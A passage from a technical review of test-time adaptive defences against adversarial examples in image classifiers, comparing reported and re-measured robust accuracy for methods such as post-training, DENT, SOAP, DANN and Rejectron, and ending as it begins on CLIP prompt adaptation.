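Athalye and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether an attack is failing. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation bound grows, and reach zero when there is no bound. Attacks with many steps should do better than single-step attacks, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If an attack on post-training failed any of these checks, it would need more work before its results could count as evidence for the defence.

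Post-training returns to the base weights after every image, so an attacker can't use earlier inputs to change how the network classifies later ones. A defence that keeps its updates would have to be tested against this kind of attack. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* describes one that creates backdoor-like behaviour in a clean network using only inputs submitted after deployment.

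No one appears to have published an independent test or replication of post-training. Croce and colleagues do not include it in their nine case studies or their index of 14 further defences. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, would not have covered it either, because its rules exclude randomised models and models that optimise during inference.

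## Other defences that adapt at test time

The best available evidence about post-training comes from other researchers' attacks on similar defences. Between them, Croce et al. and Chen et al. retested twelve published defences, and few of the reported gains remained under stronger attacks.

### Changing the model or changing the image

Croce and colleagues distinguish two ways to adapt. Input purification alters the image before passing it to a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Model adaptation, which includes post-training, changes the classifier's weights, its internal activations or the statistics it uses to rescale them.

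Purification is easier to deploy than adapting the classifier's weights. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (2023) points out that a defender who adapts the weights needs access to them and may have to keep several versions of the network in memory at once. Post-training has this memory problem because two images that arrive together usually need two different networks.

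*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-supervised Learning* presents a typical purifier, SOAP. It relies on a self-supervised task, meaning one that needs no human labels. In the version that Croce and colleagues tested, the defender makes two altered copies of the image, $a_1(x')$ and $a_2(x')$, and measures how much the classifier's outputs for them differ:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x') = \left\| f(a_1(x')) - f(a_2(x')) \right\|_2 .$$

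An attack tends to increase this difference, so the defender changes the image in five PGD steps to reduce it. The defender repeats the search with eleven different bounds and classifies the version with the smallest difference.

SOAP's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.02%, measured on FGSM images computed on the base model. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole procedure and measured 3.7%. In the original results, single-step FGSM was often a stronger attack than PGD, which was a warning sign.

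Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested are purifiers. The other two count as model adaptation, but neither updates the network's weights at test time. Chen and colleagues attacked two defences that do update weights, so their retests are the most relevant to post-training.

### Runtime masking and cleansing

Yi-Hsuan Wu, Chia-Hung Yuan and Shan-Hung Wu introduced runtime masking and cleansing in 2020. It is the closest relative of post-training, because it also fine-tunes the network on labelled training images chosen for each submitted image. The difference is that it chooses them by similarity instead of by class. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it worked as follows:

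1. Before deployment, the defender makes four adversarial examples for every clean training image and stores them all, about 250,000 images in total.
2. When an image arrives, the defender records the activations in the network's second-to-last layer and finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar activations.
3. The defender fine-tunes the network on those neighbours, using their correct labels.
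4. The updated network classifies the image, and the defender keeps its weights as the starting point for the next one.

If $N(x')$ is the set of neighbours, the fine-tuning aims for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(u,v) \in N(x')} L(\theta, u, v),$$

where $u$ is a stored image and $v$ its label. Nothing limits the neighbours to two classes. If those of an attacked deer include deer, frogs and birds, the network trains on all three, so the correct class is less likely to be missing than in Yan and Ng's pair.

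Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images from each dataset. The last column gives the lower result from the two versions of GMSA, their attack on all the networks that earlier rounds of adaptation produced.

| Dataset and base model | Base model, AutoAttack | Defence, PGD transfer | Defence, GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 44.3% | 71.7% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
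| MNIST, adversarially trained | 87.7% | 96.1% | 58.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.5% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the defence seemed to raise accuracy by 27 points under a transfer attack but lowered it by almost 5 points under GMSA. The attacker in these tests did not know the defender's random choices or the weights carried over from earlier images. Over five repetitions, the base model's accuracy averaged 43.6% and the defended model's averaged 38.5% or 39.0%, depending on the version of GMSA, with standard deviations of one to two points.

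The defence's 97.6% accuracy in the second row is higher than its 93.1% on clean images. A defence that does better on attacked images than on clean ones is probably exploiting something about the attack. Here the attacker used the same PGD settings that the defender used for the stored examples, 40 steps of 1/255 within a bound of 8/255. An attacked image of a cat may therefore resemble stored cat images that PGD perturbed in the same direction, all of them labelled "cat". GMSA perturbs images differently, which would remove this advantage.

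Yan and Ng's test of post-training corresponds to the PGD transfer column. Runtime masking and cleansing gained more than post-training in that kind of test but kept none of the gain. Post-training might lose less, since it returns to the base weights after every image and trains only on perturbed images. Runtime masking and cleansing also trains on clean images, and it raised the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%. It may have lost some robustness in exchange for that improvement.

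### Defensive entropy minimisation

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) presents DENT, short for defensive entropy minimisation. At test time, DENT updates a small set of the network's parameters to make the network more confident about the test images. It uses no training images at this stage.

These parameters belong to batch normalisation, a common operation that keeps activations on a similar scale. It turns an activation $a$ into

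$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ describe typical activations, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ during training. If $a = 7$, $\mu = 5$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the result is 2. An ordinary network uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ saved from training, but DENT can estimate them again from the test images. If the new mean is 6 instead of 5, the same activation becomes 1.25.

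DENT adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent on the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is low when the network is confident. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker tries to push an image across a class boundary, and that lowering the entropy moves predictions away from the boundary.

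Entropy carries no information about which class is correct, however. Suppose there are only two classes, and let $z$ be the first class's score minus the second's. The first class then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore increases a positive $z$ and decreases a negative one. With a single image and small enough updates, the leading class stays the same whichever parameters change, so a wrong label just gets a higher probability. To correct a label, DENT needs larger steps, more classes, new estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, or the influence of other images in the batch.

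The best version, DENT+, gives each image its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but it still uses the batch. For $b$ images with predicted probabilities $p_{i,c}$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(p_i) + \sum_c s_c \log s_c, \qquad s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{b} p_{i,c} .$$

The second term is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. That suits a random CIFAR-10 batch, which contains roughly equal numbers of images from each class.

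Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting network. DENT+ raised the robust accuracy of the Fast-FGSM model from 43.2% to 71.8%, and of a stronger model by Carmon and colleagues from 59.5% to 82.3%. Chen and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 images and added two transfer attacks. One used AutoAttack, and the other used PGD runs to search for the most confident wrong answer.

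| Base model | Base model, AutoAttack | DENT+, AutoAttack applied directly | DENT+, AutoAttack transfer | DENT+, high-confidence PGD transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Ding and colleagues | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% |

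The high-confidence attack cut the gain on the Fast-FGSM model from 27.3 points to 1.7, and left gains of 0.2 to 2.4 points across all seven models that Chen and colleagues tried. Even these gains may be overstated, because the base models faced all of AutoAttack while DENT+ faced only PGD. GMSA lowered the figures little or not at all. An attacker can therefore defeat DENT+ by pushing images further into the wrong class, without simulating the defence.

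Wang and colleagues had anticipated attackers who know about DENT. In one test, they computed AutoAttack images on a fixed, adversarially trained network and submitted them to DENT. Accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 42.0% without the defence, and they concluded that DENT still benefited from adapting after the attacker had moved. But AutoAttack is a weak transfer attack, because it returns many images unperturbed. In another test, they mixed attacked and clean images in the same batch, and DENT with ten updates was still more accurate than the fixed network.

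They did not test the effect of image order. Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 images, sort them by label and submit them in that order. DENT+ then did worse than the base model in every case. Accuracy was about 40% on the Fast-FGSM model and fell from 57.3% to 51.8% on Carmon and colleagues' model. This is probably because DENT+ has a term that spreads predictions over the classes, which pushes some predictions towards the wrong class when most images in a batch share a label, such as "cat".

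Versions that re-estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also do poorly on small batches. With one image per batch, their accuracy on clean images fell to 11.1%, close to guessing. Clean accuracy stayed near 86% for every batch size when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ kept their values from training.

Wang and colleagues also anticipated the objection that DENT merely obstructs gradients. They argue that its updates are deterministic, use only differentiable operations and help even when only one is made. Yet they write that DENT makes the attacker rely on a stale gradient, computed before the latest update. A stale gradient weakens the attack without making the network more robust, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this effect explains most of the reported gain.

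DENT's developers do not appear to have published a rebuttal. One of them, Evan Shelhamer, later co-wrote the paper in which Croce and colleagues conclude that the robustness of recent adaptive defences had been overestimated. That paper lists DENT among further defences but does not retest it. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) continues the idea of lowering entropy in purification, applying it to the image.

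### Adapting activations with the weights fixed

Two defences draw on dynamical systems theory, treating a network as a process that takes an image through a series of states. Neither changes the learned weights.

Closed-loop control, by Zhuotong Chen, Qianxiao Li and Zheng Zhang (2021), assumes that an attack distorts the network's activations more and more from layer to layer. At each layer, the defence adds a correction that moves the activations towards patterns typical of training images. Suppose two activations are nearly always equal for clean images, and an attacked image produces 5 and 3. The closest typical pattern is 4 and 4, so the corrections are −1 and +1. The defence can't correct an attack that produces a typical pattern, such as one that moves a clean image's activations from 2 and 2 to 4 and 4.

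Its developers reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50% at a bound of 2/255 and 11% at the usual bound of 8/255. Croce and colleagues had to train their own network and guess some undocumented settings. At 2/255, their version scored 34.5% on adversarial images computed on the base model, which itself scored 0%. Running PGD through the defence lowered its accuracy to 9.5%, and Auto-PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

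The developers had argued that an attack on the full defence was infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections towards zero and the gradient was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, because a corrected network can still misclassify an input and an approximate gradient was enough to break the defence.

In 2021, Kang, Song and colleagues introduced the neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) defence, which adds a layer between the network's features and its final answer. The layer solves an ODE that describes how the features change over simulated time. They train the layer to have stable equilibria, so that features starting close together end at the same point.

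A one-dimensional example shows both the appeal and the weakness. Let a feature $z$ follow

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3 ,$$

and let positive values mean "cat" and negative ones "dog". Starting values of 0.2 and 0.3 both reach almost exactly 1 by time 5, so the difference between them disappears. But if an attacker moves the starting value from 0.2 to −0.1, it ends near −1, and the layer makes the wrong answer look as certain as the right one.

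With a base model trained with TRADES, the developers reported 57.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues measured 52.2% using adversarial images computed on the base model, which scored 53.9% without the defence. With a larger base model that had 66.56% robust accuracy, the developers reported 71.28% and Croce and colleagues measured 64.20%. Croce and colleagues did not need to send gradients through the ODE layer to get these results, so a more elaborate attack might lower the figures further.

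### Croce and colleagues' nine cases

Besides SOAP, the purifiers that Croce and colleagues tested include the one by Mao and colleagues and five more:

- Wu and colleagues' defence, based on the finding that wrong labels are easier to overturn than right ones, changes the image to raise the loss for all ten classes at once.
- Anti-adversaries changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives.
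- AID-purifier trains a second network to detect attacked images, then changes the submitted image until it looks clean to that network.
- ATLD+ takes a single step of a similar kind, using a detector trained alongside the classifier.
- Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) adds random noise to the image, removes it with a generative model, and averages the predictions from ten such runs.

All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control. The claimed figure for closed-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction.

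| Defence | What it changes | Claimed | Re-measured | Base model | Time per image, relative to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | Model | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (2/255) | Model | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | Image | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | Image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
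| ATLD+ | Image | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Image | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | Image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Image | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The neural ODE, AID-purifier, and the defences by Wu and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues all weakened their base models. Anti-adversaries had no effect, as expected, since the method only reinforces the existing label. In all five cases, the base model was already robust, as it is in post-training.

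The other four defences improved base models that had little or no robustness. ADP's gain of almost 34 points is large, but the network is still less robust than ordinary adversarial training would make it. AID-purifier also helped on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where its base model scored 10.5%. Croce and colleagues measured 25.0% with the defence and note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% on this dataset.

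Some of the losses are small enough that a test on 1,000 images may not measure them reliably. Wu and colleagues' defence lowered one base model's accuracy by 2 points but made almost no difference to two others. The evidence that these defences fail to help robust models is stronger than the evidence that they harm them.

Wu and colleagues' defence is especially relevant because, like post-training, it relies on a second attack to disturb a wrong label. One of its base models came from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* and, like Yan and Ng's Fast-FGSM model, was trained on single-step attacks. This model's robust accuracy was 45.0% without the defence. With the defence, it was 54.1% when the attack targeted only the base model and 45.2% when the attack also targeted the defence. Almost all of the gain disappeared, even though the defence does contain real information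 about which labels are wrong. Post-training uses that information differently, by retraining the network, so the result does not show how well post-training would withstand such an attack.

Croce and colleagues thank the developers of the nine defences for answering their questions and mention no objections from them. They consider adaptation promising, partly because the extra computation could help the defender if attackers need even more. But the increase in runtime varies widely and doesn't provide protection by itself. The neural ODE only doubles runtime, while SOAP multiplies it by more than 500 and was still easy to break.

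### Learning from unlabelled test images

Both post-training and runtime masking and cleansing need the original training data. A defender without that data can still update the weights using a task that needs no labels, such as predicting an image's rotation. *Improving Adversarial Defense with Self-supervised Test-time Fine-tuning* proposes this for adversarially trained networks. Getting better at the extra task may not improve classification, so the method includes "meta adversarial training", which simulates the test-time update during training so that the network learns weights from which the update helps classification.

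Neither Croce and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues retested this defence. An informed attacker could probably differentiate through its updates, because the updates depend directly on the image.

*Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) treats adversarial examples as another kind of unfamiliar test data, like blurred or noisy photographs. Without adaptation, the network misclassified 93.07% of them. Adaptation helped most when the network learned from its own predicted labels on altered copies of the images. Methods that only updated batch normalisation or minimised entropy helped less. The paper suggests that altering the images smooths out the perturbation. If so, an attacker could look for a perturbation that still works after the images are altered.

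A more recent method avoids adapting to attacked images altogether. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, start with an ordinary network that has no adversarial training. They want to make it robust in a new environment where only unlabelled images are available. Their method, Teacher-guided Robust Adaptation (TgRA), uses two copies of the network. The teacher $T$ adjusts only its batch normalisation to the new images, while the student $S$ learns to agree with the teacher even when its own input is under attack:

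$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} D\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big) \right].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on robustness. The teacher's prediction replaces the correct label, so if the teacher gives a clean photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, the student learns to give about the same probability for every slightly altered version of it.

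Bianchettin and colleagues compare this with an unlabelled version of TRADES, in which the student's prediction for the attacked image must match its own prediction for the clean one. Unlike the fixed teacher's prediction, the student's clean prediction changes as it learns, and early training can damage it.

On CIFAR-10 with no change of environment, TgRA reached 88.2% accuracy on clean images and 46.4% under 20-step PGD, compared with 79.1% and 45.5% for the unlabelled version of TRADES. TgRA's result is close to that of ordinary adversarial training, but the conditions were favourable because it adapted on the same 50,000 images that the teacher had trained on with labels. The teacher's predictions for them were therefore presumably almost all correct.

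When the student instead adapted to half of the CIFAR-10 test set, 5,000 images that the teacher had never seen, robust accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 32.2%, depending on $\lambda$. Fine-tuning with PGD and the correct labels on the same images gave only 16.8%, so the teacher's probabilities may be more useful than labels alone when data are scarce. With strong noise, blur and colour changes added, TgRA's robust accuracy was at most 20.3%.

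The student's weights are fixed by the time it faces an attack, so Bianchettin and colleagues could measure its robustness as they would for any ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, they used 20-step PGD, another gradient attack called PGN, and Square Attack. On the much larger ImageNet, they used only PGD. They don't report AutoAttack results, although the standard version would be suitable here. They also didn't test an attacker who tampers with the unlabelled images used for adaptation, which would be the obvious way to exploit the method in practice.

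## Whether fresh randomness gives a gain that lasts

Most adaptive defences lost their gains once the attacker could simulate the adaptation. But an attacker cannot reproduce the defender's private random choices, and Yan and Ng attribute part of post-training's robustness to these choices. If they are right, some of the 17.7-point gain might remain against an attacker who knows everything else about the defence.

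### How much two runs of post-training differ

Yan and Ng post-trained the network twice on the same image and found that the gradient signs differed for only 8.73% of colour values. An attacker who simulates the defence once therefore gets most of the gradient signs right.

A rough calculation shows how little the disagreements cost the attacker. Let $g$ be the gradient in the defender's network, $g'$ the gradient in the attacker's simulation, and $q$ the share of signs that differ. If disagreements are as common among large gradients as among small ones, a small step of size $\alpha$ along the simulated signs raises the defender's loss by about

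$$\alpha \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(g'_i) \;\approx\; (1-2q)\,\alpha \sum_i |g_i| .$$

With $q = 0.0873$, the step has about 83% of the effect of a step computed on the defender's own network. The true figure is probably higher, because signs flip most easily where the gradient is close to zero.

The signs differed 46% of the time for ZOO and 58% of the time for Opt-Attack, the two methods that estimate gradients from queries alone. The ZOO figure has a margin of error of about 10 points because Yan and Ng checked one random colour value in each of 100 images.

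The Opt-Attack figure may be just as imprecise. Each estimate is a single measured number multiplied by a random vector. If the two runs had used separate vectors, the signs of their estimates would have differed on almost exactly 50% of the 300,000 colour values, even on a fixed network. The 58% result therefore suggests that both runs used the same vector and that the whole estimate changed sign on 58 of the 100 images.

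The small difference between runs is unsurprising, because every run starts from the same known weights $\theta_0$. For a given image, write the weights after post-training as

$$\theta(r) = \theta_0 + \bar{d} + n(r),$$

where $r$ stands for the random choices, $\bar{d}$ is the average change over all such choices, and $n(r)$ is whatever is particular to one run. The attacker knows $\theta_0$ and can estimate $\bar{d}$ by averaging a few simulated runs. Only $n(r)$ stays secret.

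### Two defences that train a new network for every batch

Randomness should matter more if the defender discards the old weights. Chen and colleagues tested two defences that train a network from scratch for each batch of test images.

One of these defences is called transductive adversarial training. "Transductive" learning means learning with the unlabelled test inputs already in hand, but the training procedure as described has no step that learns from the test images. Their arrival only triggers retraining, in which the defender runs ordinary PGD training on the labelled training set with new random choices, such as the initial weights. The defence is therefore a fairly clean test of how much private randomness helps.

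The other defence uses a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a technique for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image without labels. An encoder $E$ turns images into features, a predictor $C$ assigns classes to the features, and a discriminator $Q$ tries to tell whether the features came from a training image or a test image. Training solves roughly

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{Q}\;\left[L_{\text{class}}(E,C) - \alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}(E,Q)\right].$$

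The classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ uses the labelled training images. The discriminator is trained to lower its loss, $L_{\text{domain}}$, while the encoder is trained to raise it by making attacked test images look like training images. On CIFAR-10, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The predictor never trains on labelled adversarial examples.

In both cases, the attacker simulated the defence using its own random choices, separate from the defender's. The strongest attack on transductive adversarial training used ten simulated networks at once, and the defender then trained a new network to classify the attacked images. The table compares each defence with an adversarially trained network whose weights stay fixed. It includes the average-loss and minimum-loss versions of GMSA, which attacks a whole set of simulated networks.

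| Dataset and defence | Fixed network, AutoAttack | AutoAttack transfer | PGD transfer | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA, average | GMSA, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transductive adversarial training | 45.29% | 72.12% | 59.05% | 58.64% | 54.12% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-10, DANN | 39.49% | 66.61% | 60.54% | 53.98% | 5.53% | 8.56% |
| MNIST, transductive adversarial training | 86.61% | 96.07% | 96.48% | 95.47% | 94.27% | 95.48% |
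| MNIST, DANN | 88.92% | 97.59% | 96.66% | 96.81% | 79.37% | 6.17% |

Transductive adversarial training kept a gain of 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points on MNIST under the strongest attack tried, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues call the result "somewhat surprising", and it is the best evidence that fresh randomness can help.

DANN looked about as good under transfer attacks, but its accuracy collapsed under GMSA. On MNIST, it kept 79.37% accuracy against the average-loss version, so an evaluation that used only that version would have missed most of the drop.

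Both defences trained new networks from random initial weights, so secrecy alone cannot explain why only one resisted attack. One likely reason is that networks without adversarial training share many weaknesses, which an attacker can find on simulated copies. DANN also learns from the submitted images, so the attacker influences its training. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

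### What stronger attacks might do

The gain on CIFAR-10 is probably smaller than 8.8 points. The fixed network was tested against all four attacks in AutoAttack, while the retrained networks were tested only against PGD-based attacks that used cross-entropy loss and no restarts. Testing with plain PGD overstated the robustness of Yan and Ng's two kinds of base model by about three points. If the PGD-based attacks overstated the retrained networks' robustness by a similar amount, the gain would be about six points.

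Attacking more simulated networks at once also makes the attack stronger. With ten networks, accuracy was 54.12%, compared with 59.05% for PGD on a single network. The Fixed Point Attack did little better than PGD. This is expected if training doesn't use the test images, because each round then just attacks another randomly trained network.

It is possible to estimate how much more an attacker could gain by simulating further networks. For one image, let $a(\delta)$ be the probability that a newly trained network classifies it correctly under the perturbation $\delta$, and let $\hat{a}_m(\delta)$ be the share of $m$ simulated networks that do so. If the attacker finds the perturbation $\hat\delta$ that minimises $\hat{a}_m$, then

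$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{a}_m(\hat\delta)\right] \;\leq\; \min_\delta a(\delta) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[a(\hat\delta)\right].$$

The middle term is the accuracy under the best possible attack by someone who does not know the random choices. The right side corresponds to accuracy on a new network, which was 54.12%. The left side corresponds to accuracy on the ten simulated networks, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If the unreported accuracy was 50%, more simulated networks could lower the 54.12% by about four points at most. If it was 20%, most of the remaining robustness could be an effect of using too few networks. PGD does not find the exact minimum, so comparing the two accuracies would be only a rough check.

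A different loss function might also help the attacker, who wants to fool as many networks as possible. Neither version of GMSA directly maximizes that number. Capping each network's contribution to the loss once it gives a wrong answer would come closer.

If an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly, retraining also gives them a new chance each time. The defender could keep one secret network instead of retraining, but then the attacker could study that network through queries.

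Some of the benefit may also come from differences between the networks, whether or not the attacker knows their weights. Suppose no perturbation of an image can fool more than 30% of the possible networks. A randomly chosen network then classifies the image correctly at least 70% of the time, but a vote among many of them is always correct, even if the attacker knows all their weights. If some perturbation fools 60% of the networks, a randomly chosen one is still correct 40% of the time, while the vote may always fail. Comparing retraining with a fixed ensemble of such networks, attacked directly, could show how much secrecy adds.

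Even if the gain from retraining holds up, post-training may not produce the same gain, because it makes a limited change to known weights instead of starting from random ones. Runtime masking and cleansing is a closer comparison because it also fine-tunes existing weights, and GMSA wiped out that defense's gain despite its private random choices.

### What a batch of test images makes possible in theory

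There is also a different, theoretical reason to adapt at test time that does not depend on secrecy. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) considers a learner that receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test examples and has to label only those test examples. The attacker knows the training data, the true labels and the learning method, and perturbs the test examples before the learner receives them.

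Their result uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line, which label the points inside them as positive, have a VC dimension of 2. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

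The learner picks any classifier from the set that meets two conditions:

- It gives the correct label to every training example and to everything within the perturbation bound of it.
- It gives a single label, right or wrong, to everything within the bound of each submitted test example.

The clean version of a test example lies within the bound of the submitted version, so the classifier gives both the same label. Any error on an attacked example is therefore also an error on the clean one. Since the clean training and test examples come from the same distribution, a classifier that is perfect on the first group is unlikely to be wrong on much of the second. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors is at most

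$$\frac{d \log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\delta$ now stands for the chance that the guarantee fails. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 1.5%. The best known guarantee for a classifier fixed before the test grows exponentially with $d$, with a factor of $2^d$, or 1,024, where this one has 10. Montasser and colleagues compare upper bounds, so this does not prove that a fixed classifier must do worse.

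The result assumes that some classifier in the set makes no errors at twice the attacker's bound, because the region around a submitted example can extend that far from the clean one. Without such a classifier, the limit becomes twice the lowest achievable error at the wider bound, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. On CIFAR-10, the wider bound would be 16/255, where *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports only 30.65% robust accuracy for PGD training. Twice an error of 69% is more than 100%, so the guarantee would be vacuous unless much better classifiers exist. The guarantee also covers only two-class problems, and large networks can have a VC dimension greater than the number of training images.

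Post-training handles one image at a time, so it could not use this guarantee anyway. Montasser and colleagues note that if a method's guarantee holds for a single test input, running the whole procedure on each new input gives an ordinary classifier with the same robust error. The same argument shows that deterministic post-training is a fixed function of the image. Their own method avoids this by using a large batch. The attacker has to perturb the whole batch before the learner chooses a classifier, and a few of the perturbations may succeed, but most will not.

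### Allowing the classifier to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes the limit on perturbations and lets the attacker replace any number of test examples with anything. The learner may refuse to classify some examples. Refusal is necessary because an attacker who finds one misclassified image can fill the whole test set with copies of it.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled data. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees on many test examples, and rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a chosen share of the test examples.

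The method assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the set of classifiers and stays the same at test time. The true rule is then one of the possible rivals to $h$, so the search cannot stop while $h$ still makes many errors on accepted examples. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it is also unlikely to reject many clean test examples from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test examples that it accepts and misclassifies and the share of original clean examples that it would reject are both at most

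$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With the same numbers as before, each limit is about 17%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better in general, and that a strong guarantee needs many test examples as well as many training examples. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) reports that they proved such guarantees require unlabelled test examples.

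The learner makes no random choices, so the attacker can work out in advance which examples it will reject, but the guarantee still holds. In this setting, the defender's advantage comes from the batch and the option to abstain.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of URejectron, which decides what to reject without needing labels. It trains one model to tell training images from test images and rejects the images that look most like test images. Their attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 out of 256. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test set, misclassified 76.78% of the test images it accepted. URejectron had a low error rate and rejected few clean images.

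Chen and colleagues found that this success did not extend to harder cases. They ran the same simplified version of URejectron with an 18-layer network on ten classes of German traffic signs, using test sets that were half normal and half attacked images. It worked against PGD images, but when they used Carlini and Wagner's attack, many adversarial images passed as normal and caused large errors. When they slightly brightened the normal images, URejectron rejected all of them, although the underlying classifier still labelled 98.90% correctly.

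These failures are consistent with the theorem. It applies to the full algorithm, which searches over pairs of classifiers, whereas the simplified version trains one network to separate two sets of images and can miss small perturbations. The theorem's limit on rejections also covers only images from the original distribution, which does not include brightened images. But the failures show that the guarantee offers little assurance about the simplified version, which is the one people can run on deep networks.

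*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) returns to small perturbations and combines a batch with the option to abstain. Suppose the bound is 9 and an attacker raises a colour value from 100 to 109. The learner looks for a classifier that gives a single label to everything within 3 of 103, which is a third of the way from the clean value to the submitted one. The classifier accepts the submitted image only if it also gives a single label to everything within 3 of 109. Both ranges include 106, so such a classifier must give an accepted image the same label as the clean one.

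This approach needs a classifier that makes no errors at two thirds of the attacker's bound, whereas Montasser and colleagues need one at twice the bound. The limit on errors is the same. However, the learner sees only the submitted value, 109, and does not know where 103 is. It must look for a classifier that is stable around every point within 6 of 109. Such a classifier may not exist, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

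Palumbo and colleagues also developed a practical version for deep networks and tested it with AutoAttack, GMSA and an attack designed for classifiers that abstain. They report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. But their measure counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success. A system that labels half of the attacked images correctly, rejects a quarter and misclassifies the rest would score 75% on this measure and 50% on ordinary robust accuracy. The 73.9% is therefore not directly comparable with Yan and Ng's 64.5%, because post-training has to label every image.

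## Adapting prompts in vision-language classifiers

Post-training updates a whole network for every image and needs labelled training images of the candidate classes. Since 2024, researchers have developed test-time defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. These defences need much less computation than post-training and usually no labelled images for the task. Most adjust only the text prompts, or a few extra inputs that work like prompts.

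### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks that its developers trained together on a huge collection of captioned images. The image encoder $F$ turns an image into a vector. The text encoder turns a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" into another vector of the same length. To classify an image, the user supplies one prompt per class, and CLIP picks the class whose vector $g_c$ points most nearly in the same direction as the image's. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, write the probability of class $c$ as

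$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(F(x), g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(F(x), g_j)/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.01 .$$

Because $\tau$ is small, slight differences in direction change the probabilities a lot. If the only two classes are "cat" and "dog", with cosines of 0.25 and 0.23, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 88%.

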